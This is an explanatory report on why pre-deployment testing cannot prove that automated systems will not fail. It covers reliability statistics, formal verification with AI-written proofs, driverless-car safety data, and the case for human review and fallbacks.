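# Why testing cannot rule out the failure of an automated system, and what human review and fallbacks add

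## The argument and the terms it uses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) argues that however rigorously anyone tests an automated system, "there will always be situations for which the system fails", and that the American public deserves human review to guard against these "outlying or unexpected scenarios". In this report, an automated system is software that makes or shapes a decision or an action without a person doing each step. It may use machine learning, as a program that reads mammograms does, or only a list of rules.

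The Blueprint is a white paper of five principles, and the argument appears in the last of them, on human alternatives. In a disclaimer at the front, the Office declared the paper non-binding and not part of US government policy. Its web pages are now archived. President Donald Trump's executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything that agencies had done under a revoked AI order of October 2023. The 2025 order does not name the Blueprint, which is a year older than the revoked order and needed no repeal because it had no legal force. Human review and fallbacks are not among the themes of the White House's March 2026 AI framework, as listed in AP's *White House releases AI policy framework for Congress, with six guiding principles*. A budget-office memorandum still requires federal agencies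 to provide appeals and fail-safes for their riskiest AI uses, though a few appeared to have missed the April 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The argument does not depend on the paper's standing. It consists of three claims: that testing before use is incomplete, that people should be able to review the outlying cases, and that a fallback should be ready for when the system fails. Logic and probability can settle much of the claim about testing, but the claims about review and fallbacks depend on how well reviewers and fallbacks perform. For example, a reviewer who approves everything adds no protection, however incomplete the tests were.

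### A door with a card reader

The White House gave the example of a fallback in which a building manager can open a door when the card-access system fails. Suppose an installer fits a card reader to an office building and tries a few dozen cards, some valid and some cancelled, before the owner relies on it. *Pre-deployment testing* means all the checks, like these, that anyone runs before a system goes into real use. The card reader's *operating conditions* are the situations that arise in use and how often each occurs: mostly good cards, occasionally a cracked one, and very rarely a power cut. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advised that test conditions should mirror the conditions of use as closely as possible, and that a new site may need new tests.

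An *unexpected scenario* is a situation that the designers did not anticipate and the tests did not cover. For example, an employee marries, the personnel office enters the new surname, and the database removes the old access card while the employee is on the roof terrace. Engineers group failures with the same kind of cause into a *failure class*. A burnt-out card reader is a hardware fault, a program that rejects 29 February has a logic error, and a new employee whose record has not arrived is a case of missing data. This grouping helps an owner prepare for a class of failures without foreseeing the particular failure. A mechanical key, for instance, lets the employee off the terrace whatever went wrong with the database.

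The manager with the key is the *fallback*, the arrangement that takes over when the system fails or stops, or when someone contests its result. Some systems can also switch to a *safe state*, in which they do no further harm. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. A door has no single safe state, because it should be unlocked in a fire but locked against a burglar.

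If the manager's master card has to go through the same reader, a dead reader disables both the system and its backup, which is called a *common-mode failure*. Separate equipment reduces the risk but does not remove it. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder to handle than others, so one channel's failure suggests that the demand was hard and that the other channel may fail too. We therefore cannot assume that two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together only once in a million. A human backup has a similar weakness, since a manager who consults the same faulty staff list as the system will turn away the same employee.

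*Human review* means that a person examines a case and has the power to change the outcome. That power can be missing in practice. The White House cited a patient who went without pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. The US government's personnel office distinguishes examining a case from approving an output in its guidance on hiring, which MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* summarises. If an official reads the underlying record and decides on that basis, the official has made the decision. If the official only ratifies the output, the guidance treats the output as a principal basis for the decision. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it, makes reviewers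 more likely to ratify. *Deferral* is a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, as when a card reader that cannot read a worn card rings the manager's desk.

### What incomplete testing implies

The claim about testing has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that no finite set of tests can prove that a system won't fail. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". This is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying every one. An installer with 300 cards could do this in an afternoon, but the tests wouldn't show what happens in a power cut or when two people present cards at once.

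The result of a physical test can also depend on chance. A 2009 article in the magazine Cabinet gives the example of trials in which engineers throw birds into jet engines. An engine may fail because two birds happen to strike the same fan blade, or pass because none strikes the designated points. Even a clean pass leaves doubt about how engines will perform in flight, because a controlled test simplifies real conditions.

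On the strong reading, which is what the words "there will always be" mean, every system will fail somewhere. This does not follow from the weak reading. Similarly, searching a house and finding no mouse does not prove that the house has none, but it does not prove that there is one either.

A short formula makes the gap exact. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability *p* that a program contains no fault of the kind that matters. If it does contain one, let *q* be the chance that it fails on any single demand, a demand being one occasion for the program to do its job. The chance that the program gets through *n* independent demands without failing is then

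P(no failure in *n* demands) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term covers the faulty programs and shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, while the first term does not depend on *n*. If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 1 in 10,000, then after a million demands the second term is almost zero, but the chance that the program has never failed is still 0.9. The strong reading requires *p* to be zero, which the incompleteness of testing does not imply. The same numbers support the weak reading, because a program with the fault will pass 1,000 tests in a row about 90 per cent of the time.

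Littlewood and Rushby treat *p* as above zero only for very simple software, which they call "possibly perfect" because it may never fail however long it runs. The main protection system at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that this code was faultless, and the system was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that it had no design faults was at least arguable. For a program, evidence for such a claim can include a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which no amount of testing can provide. Reliability researchers still use a probability of this kind, for example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

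Perfection in this sense is narrow, which gives defenders of the strong reading some room. It excludes worn and broken hardware, and it depends on a list of critical failures that may itself be wrong. The sociologist John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) uses the case of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose fuselage failed in 1988, to dispute the assumption that every failure results from an error someone could in principle have foreseen. Downer calls the exceptions "epistemic accidents". *Rational Accidents*, which makes the argument at book length, holds that undetectable errors can survive the most rigorous assessment, while treating the reliability of civil aviation as a remarkable achievement that needs explaining. Downer's argument gives better reasons for the weak reading, that errors can survive, but does not show that they always do.

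Experience could not settle the matter either. A system that has run for thirty years may fail tomorrow, so no observation can count against the strong reading's claim that it will fail. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the same difficulty for the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts are prone to fail. No accident-free record, however long, excludes a future accident.

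The case for review and fallbacks rests on the fact that nobody can tell for certain which systems are free of faults, so it doesn't require every system to fail somewhere. An owner who gives the card reader a 99 per cent chance of being faultless still has good reason to keep a key, because a key costs very little and a person trapped on a roof in January may come to serious harm. Where a fallback is expensive, the owner has to weigh its cost against how often the system is likely to fail and how much harm would result. The claim that every system fails somewhere doesn't help with that decision, because it includes no failure rate.

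### When a person can step in

A person can intervene before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards on appeal. The White House wanted human consideration before an automated system directly intervenes in high-risk matters such as criminal sentencing or medical care. Prior review can stop the harm altogether, but it takes staff time on every case, including the great majority that the system gets right, and there may not be enough staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) attributes the view in the title to an official at the US Agriculture Department.

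Human takeover during operation suits what the White House called time-critical systems, including building access, voting, essential parts of healthcare and any system that can withhold wages. Help should be available immediately and, if possible, before harm occurs. For building access, the manager has to be in or near the building and know which door is affected.

Appeals take less staff time, because staff review only the cases that someone contests. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system left people without an appeal, while many states let voters respond when software rejects a ballot signature. But appeals reveal only the errors that hurt someone who notices. People complain within minutes when a door wrongly stays shut, but there may be no complaint when it wrongly opens for a thief, so an organisation that counts complaints can miss that error.

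### What a fallback should be like

The White House set seven conditions for human review and fallback. Both should be proportionate, with more staff and closer oversight where a system has more control over people's rights, opportunities or access to services. They should be accessible, and organisations should test this with people who have trouble using the automated system, since those people may need help most. Colorado's unemployment system required claimants to own a smartphone to prove their identity, and offered no readily available human alternative. The human route should also be convenient, meaning not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated one, and equitable, both in its results and in who can reach it. It should be timely, but how quickly people need help depends on the system. Someone at a locked door needs it within a few minutes, while a disputed bill can perhaps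 take longer.

The condition that a fallback be effective includes the most requirements. When a reviewer overrules the system, the organisation should enter the new decision in every part of the system, undo what followed from the old one, and take steps to prevent a repeat. By this standard, someone must not only let the employee in from the terrace but also restore the card record and find out why a change of surname deleted it. The last condition is that the organisation maintain the fallback for as long as it uses the automated system. This may be the easiest condition to neglect, because people seldom use the fallback when the system is reliable, and after six years without a failure they may have forgotten where the key is.

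The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy defended human review as a check on automated systems, though it conceded that people make mistakes and that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer". It asked for regular training against automation bias and continuing assessment of whether the human part of a system works. It also wanted a new system to perform at least as well as people already do before it is used. Comparing results with and without review can show that reviewers add errors. Suppose a system gets 2 cases in 100 wrong, and reviewers who look at all 100 correct one of those errors but change two correct decisions to wrong ones. The public then faces three errors instead of two.

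## A multiplier and a flight computer, or how much testing would be enough

Dijkstra's remark about bugs ends a short argument about hardware. The university in Eindhoven where Dijkstra worked had acquired a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers (numbers of 27 binary digits). In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could tell whether this circuit was correct.

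Testing the multiplier exhaustively would mean trying every pair of factors. Each factor has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, or about 18 million billion. A single multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take about 11,400 years. Dijkstra put the time at over 10,000 years.

The circuit will therefore perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its working life. The owner still needs every one of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which will come up. The author of a payroll program, for example, writes "hours times rate" without knowing the hours or the rate. In Dijkstra's view, programmers can work this way only if the circuit is completely correct.

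Testers who look only at a multiplier's inputs and outputs can test just a sample of the possible pairs of numbers. That sample may miss a whole class of difficult pairs, such as those where a carry has to pass through every digit of the result. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to look inside the mechanism and use its structure.

Long multiplication shows how much work this can save. Suppose the circuit goes through the second factor one binary digit at a time, from the right. Whenever the digit is , it adds a copy of the first factor, shifted to the matching position, to a running total. After *k* steps, the total should equal the first factor times the number formed by the last *k* digits of the second. This is true before the first step, since both are zero. If it is true after one step, it is also true after the next, and proving this takes only two cases, a digit of 0 and a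 digit of 1. After 27 steps the total is therefore the full product for all 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors. Dijkstra used the same tools, a list of cases and mathematical induction, to prove small programs correct, but admitted that writing out such a proof for every simple loop would be impractical.

Large programs also need very reliable parts. Dijkstra estimated the chance that a program with *N* parts is correct as *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that each part is correct. If a program has 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is only about 37 per cent.

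Faster machines have raised the limit on exhaustive testing. A thousand processor cores, each testing a million pairs of numbers a second, could try every pair for Dijkstra's multiplier in about seven months. But ordinary processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and the same cores would need about 10²² years to test all 2¹²⁸ pairs.

### What a run of clean tests is worth

A sample still provides some evidence, and a short calculation gives the amount. Let *p* now stand for the chance of a wrong answer on one test (this was *q* in the formula of the previous section). The chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent, which makes the upper limit on *p* the solution of

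(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were higher than this, a run of *n* clean tests would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is this good. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

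If the installer of the card reader tries 30 cards and the reader handles them all correctly, the limit is 3/30, so the reader may still fail on as many as one card in ten. Running Dijkstra's multiplier on random pairs for 24 hours gives 4.3 billion tests, and if every answer is right, the limit on *p* is about 7 in 10 billion. This is excellent for a user whose numbers are just as random, but there are so many pairs that 12 million products could still be wrong.

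Safety engineers often want 99 per cent confidence, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a protection system such as the one at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Claiming that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and claiming no more than one in 10,000 requires 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as much testing. The same statistics apply to cars, with miles in place of demands.

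### What the bound assumes

Test inputs have to come from the operating conditions, in the proportions that occur there. Suppose a multiplier fails whenever one of the factors is zero. Random 27-bit pairs include a zero about once in 67 million tries, so a million random tests will probably miss the fault, while a shop doing its accounts may multiply by zero every few minutes. The formula would give an upper limit of 3 failures in a million, which would be correct for random pairs but useless to the shop. Littlewood says that reliability is always a property of a product in a particular environment, and that testers can't yet measure it in one environment and calculate it for another. At Sizewell B, the tests available to the licensing assessors were intensive but did not represent the demands that the reactor would make, so the assessors had to rely on expert judgement. The experts would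 support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the one in 10,000 originally wanted.

The system also has to stay the same. A repair may introduce a new fault, and earlier tests give no information about it. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the tests since the last change. Even a one-line correction after 4,000 failure-free demands resets the count to zero. A product updated every fortnight may never accumulate a long enough run.

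Finally, the checker has to catch every wrong answer. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it contains the same mistake as the program, no number of tests will reveal that mistake. Checking can also take up most of the time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The algorithm alone could handle about a million cases a second on each processor core, but the rate fell to 320 when a second program checked the answers.

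### A billion flights

In 1993 Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long it would take to test the software that controls an aircraft. The requirement for such systems had traditionally been a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. The paper's main example uses the strictest case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight.

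A program does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs are random. A program with a design fault fails whenever certain inputs arrive, and nobody can predict when the weather, the pilot and the sensors will next produce them.

At one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies, which would make the expected wait 114,000 years. One failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. By the 3/*n* rule, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

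The numbers are this large because flight software reads at least ten inputs a second. That makes 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure on each input has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli assumed that this chance stays constant during the flight. If it changes, testers have to measure it separately for each stage, which takes even longer. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs doesn't remove the problem, because the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

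### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait

As developers test a program and repair the bugs they find, the times between failures usually get longer. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how reliable the program is after the latest repair. If the curve could be trusted when extended far enough, it might replace the million years of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on less than 0.1 per cent by its sixth recorded version. The logarithm of its failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as bugs were removed. They extended the line and calculated that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years.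 Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli were generous in assuming that the straight line continues far beyond the data.

The model cannot help because a developer has to find a bug before repairing it. Near the required level, the remaining bugs are so rare that finding the next one takes about as long as the test the model was supposed to replace.

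Littlewood observed the same pattern at much lower levels of reliability. Developers of a command and control system had run it for 6,380 seconds by its 40th failure, when the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure they had run it for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause failures. In IBM's records for nine products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

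### Starting with some confidence

An assessor usually has an opinion of a system before the test begins, perhaps because its makers are careful or an earlier version did well. Littlewood and Strigini worked out in 1993 how much a test without failures should improve that opinion. Their method is Bayesian, which means it starts with a weight for each possible failure rate and adjusts the weights to fit the evidence.

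Take first an assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely. With a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean test lasting *t*₀ hours is e^(−λ*t*₀), so after the test the assessor weights each rate in that proportion. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and its average over the new weights is

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. Littlewood's way of putting this is that a system that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running for the same period again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next ten-hour flight is still about 1 per cent. For that chance to be one in a billion, *t*₀ has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

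The assessor can include earlier reasons for confidence in the formula by treating them as *b* hours of failure-free running already observed, which replaces *t*₀ with *b* + *t*₀. If the test lasts 10,000 hours, which is more than a year, the assessor can conclude that the system meets the aircraft requirement only by starting with confidence worth 9,999,990,000 hours. The test supplies one millionth of the total, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed before the test.

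That belief would need its own evidence. The civil aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines recommend good development practices but set no numerical failure probability for software, on the grounds that no available method could give enough confidence in one. Littlewood accepts that such practices are necessary but found no evidence that they are sufficient for 10⁻⁹.

The software may still be reliable. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate in advance, and notes that the service records of recent airliners had borne out the claims made for them. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket were no less competent, but their software failed disastrously.

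### Systems that testing can settle

Some automated systems have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. At the rate in Ashmore's tests, a 32-core computer would need less than 24 hours to try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. That input has 27 binary digits, half as many as the multiplier's, so the number of cases is the square root of the multiplier's. If a monitoring program has to shut down a machine under a few million conditions, testers can try just those. They would then know that it never misses a required shutdown, but not whether it sometimes shuts the machine down unnecessarily.

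Knowing a program's structure can reduce a large set of inputs to a few that need testing. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes a method of sorting the inputs into classes and proving that if the program is right for one input in a class, it is right for all of them. One passing test per class then completes the proof that the program is correct.

Slow systems are another exception. To calculate how large this exception is, Butler and Finelli kept the requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, however rarely inputs arrive in real use.

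| Inputs in real use | Expected time to the first failure on test |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

If a system gets one input a day in use, testers running ten a second can get through about 2,400 years of use in a day. Butler and Finelli warned against relying on this. A flight computer needs ten inputs a second, and testers can't lower that rate to make testing easier. Systems that get inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and testers also have to check every answer. Still, a system that makes one decision a day on a short record may well run in a tenth of a second. Finding 400 million realistic records with known correct answers would be harder.

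Many systems also don't need to be nearly as reliable as a flight computer. Ashmore argues that even a rough measurement showing modest reliability is useful, because engineers otherwise put an invented number in their safety calculations. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical device back each other up. The device fails with a probability of 10⁻², and a separate part of the system fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵. If the engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will spend their effort on the separate part. But if they can justify only a failure probability of 10⁻² for the program, the program and the device fail together with a probability of about 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), so the pair deserves attention first.

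### Proof in place of testing

The argument about long multiplication was an informal *proof* that covered every pair without testing any. In formal verification, someone writes a *specification*, which states mathematically what the program should do, and then a computer-checkable proof that the program meets it. A valid proof covers every input that the specification allows, including those no tester would have thought of.

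Until recently, proving a program correct took too much work for most software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes twelve years of work on formal methods, followed by a move to testing with random inputs, which found real bugs in programs of millions of lines. The core of the seL4 operating system has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof that it meets its specification has about 165,000. When the developers added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Critics had predicted this difficulty in 1979, when they argued that programs change too often for anyone to keep proving them correct.

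AI has reduced the human work involved. Language models can write the proofs, and because a conventional program checks each step, nobody has to trust the model. Donaldson dates the decisive improvement to the models of late 2025. In September of that year, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models on 4,006 programming tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the best model solved 38 per cent. Progress was faster in Dafny, a language that fills in many proof steps automatically. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on a test where models restore missing hints so that the checker accepts a program, the best score rose from about 68 to 89 per cent between the original study and a later one.

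Larger projects followed in 2026. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a Claude model the 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. The model proved all of them without human help. It also proved all 318 lemmas in another collection, of which earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how a team of coding agents moved CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, into Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, but the agents had a finished proof to follow.

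In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, which WhatsApp also uses. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that AI agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean. The proof is about the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so it also covers errors that the compiler might have introduced. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company is using AI agents in a similar way on its own cryptographic library. Such work weakens Dijkstra's objection that proofs are too laborious for ordinary programs, at least where someone can write down exactly what the program should do.

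### What a proof leaves open

A program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) gives an example from a project in which AI agents wrote both definitions and proofs. In one protocol, two people were supposed to end up with a shared secret key, but the agents defined the key as a combination of both people's private strings. Neither person had both strings, so neither could have computed the key. Lean checks whether a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether anyone could use the protocol the theorem describes. The researchers found the mistake when they reviewed the definitions.

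The Signal team put most of its effort into specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes its members as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Human experts reviewed every specification. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications were strict enough to exclude those two faults. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting its own exam.

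A proof also depends on a description of the machine. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to take on trust. It also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work. If the processor differs from its description, or a memory chip wears out, the phone may fail even though the theorem remains true. A proof may also assume that no other program is writing to the same file when one is. The Signal proof covers the encryption library, so it would probably not reveal code added elsewhere in the app to copy messages before encryption.

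The checker is software and can have bugs. Lean has had some, but programmers have written its small central checking program several times in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Such bugs seem a minor worry compared with a wrong specification, which every version would accept.

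For many automated systems, nobody knows how to write the specification. Encryption has exact rules, but no one has a mathematical definition of what a tumour looks like in a mammogram. A proof about a program that reads mammograms can therefore show that it won't crash, but not that it will find a tumour. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even with conventional software, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

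The card reader from the previous section has a one-sentence specification: the door opens for every card in the database and for no other. A programmer could prove that the software meets it. When the change of surname removed the employee's card from the database, the door stayed shut as specified, but the employee still needed someone with a key.

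## Driverless cars and the San Francisco blackout

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

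This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate precisely, testers have to wait for deaths to happen. After *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. The death rate of safer cars would take longer to measure, since halving the rate doubles the distance needed for the same number of deaths.

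Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars' rate is no higher. Google's test cars, the forerunners of today's Waymo taxis, had driven only 1.3 million miles by 2015, and two of their 11 crashes had injured someone.

### Evidence from cars already on the road

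In December 2025 Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. Jones asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and Tesla alone sells more than a million cars a year.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what would justify allowing large numbers of driverless cars onto the roads, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars would already be there. Strigini compared the cars to airliners. Past records show that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but regulators have to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before their designers correct the defects.

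A larger fleet also shortens the wait without reducing the number of people who die during it. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people will die over 8.8 billion miles, whether the driving takes 400 years or 14. Some people would accept this to have safer roads sooner, and Strigini mentions another RAND report that recommends early adoption for that reason. But early adoption shifts risk from future road users to present ones, who may not have agreed to it.

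A company can limit the risk by starting with a few cars and adding more as the record improves. Each stage then provides evidence for the next, as long as the software, the roads and the weather stay much the same.

### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first and last rows are calculated from the percentages it publishes.

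| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance does not explain differences this large. If 58 serious crashes were expected, the probability of three or fewer would be practically zero. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate the injury crash rate to within about 15 per cent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, so other researchers can repeat it. The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo raised the figures for injuries of any kind to allow for unreported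 crashes, but not those for serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison is probably a little unfair to Waymo.

The improvement is smallest for collisions from behind, which account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, including those caused by other drivers, which a safer robotaxi can't prevent.

The record is not yet enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. Waymo also updated the software during those miles, which further weakens the statistical evidence.

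The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo's human benchmarks leave them out. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car made contact with something, so the total does not include a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found such problems, including disruption to emergency services, alongside the reduced risk of crashes.

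### Why rare situations are hard to exhaust

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that engineers may keep finding situations that a driverless car handles badly, even if they correct the software each time, because surprises on the road may have a *heavy tail*. A heavy tail means a huge number of kinds of surprise, each very rare, that together happen often enough to matter.

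Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares looking for rare road situations to studying a lottery. Someone who examines a million tickets will probably not find a grand prize, even though grand prizes exist. Many rare situations are combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car at a stop sign should stop and then go if a pedestrian is leaning on the sign, but if a road worker is holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns it around.

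Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars in two cities each meet ten surprises per million miles. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, and each kind comes up once in a million miles on average. The second has 100,000 kinds, and each comes up once in 10 billion miles. Engineers correct the software perfectly the first time each kind appears. If there are *K* kinds, each with probability *p* per mile, the rate of surprises that the engineers have not yet corrected after *n* miles is about

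*K* × *p* × e^(−*pn*)

| Miles driven | Surprises per million miles, 10 kinds | Surprises per million miles, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 9.999 |
| 10 million | 0.0005 | 9.99 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 9.9 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 9.0 |
| 10 billion | practically 0 | 3.7 |

In the second city, engineers make about 1,000 corrections in the first 100 million miles. Every correction works, but together they reduce the rate of surprises by only 1 per cent. Real roads have common surprises as well as rare ones, so the first corrections help a great deal and later ones help less, as Littlewood found with repairs to ordinary software.

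The result depends heavily on the assumption that each correction fixes only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds instead formed 1,000 families of 100, and correcting one member corrected the whole family, the rate after 100 million miles would fall from 10 to 3.7 rather than to 9.9. The 2018 post accepts that generalising from observed cases will help. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues, more pessimistically, that rare problems differ in kind, so fixing one will not fix the others. Which view is closer to the truth depends on the software and cannot be determined from this calculation.

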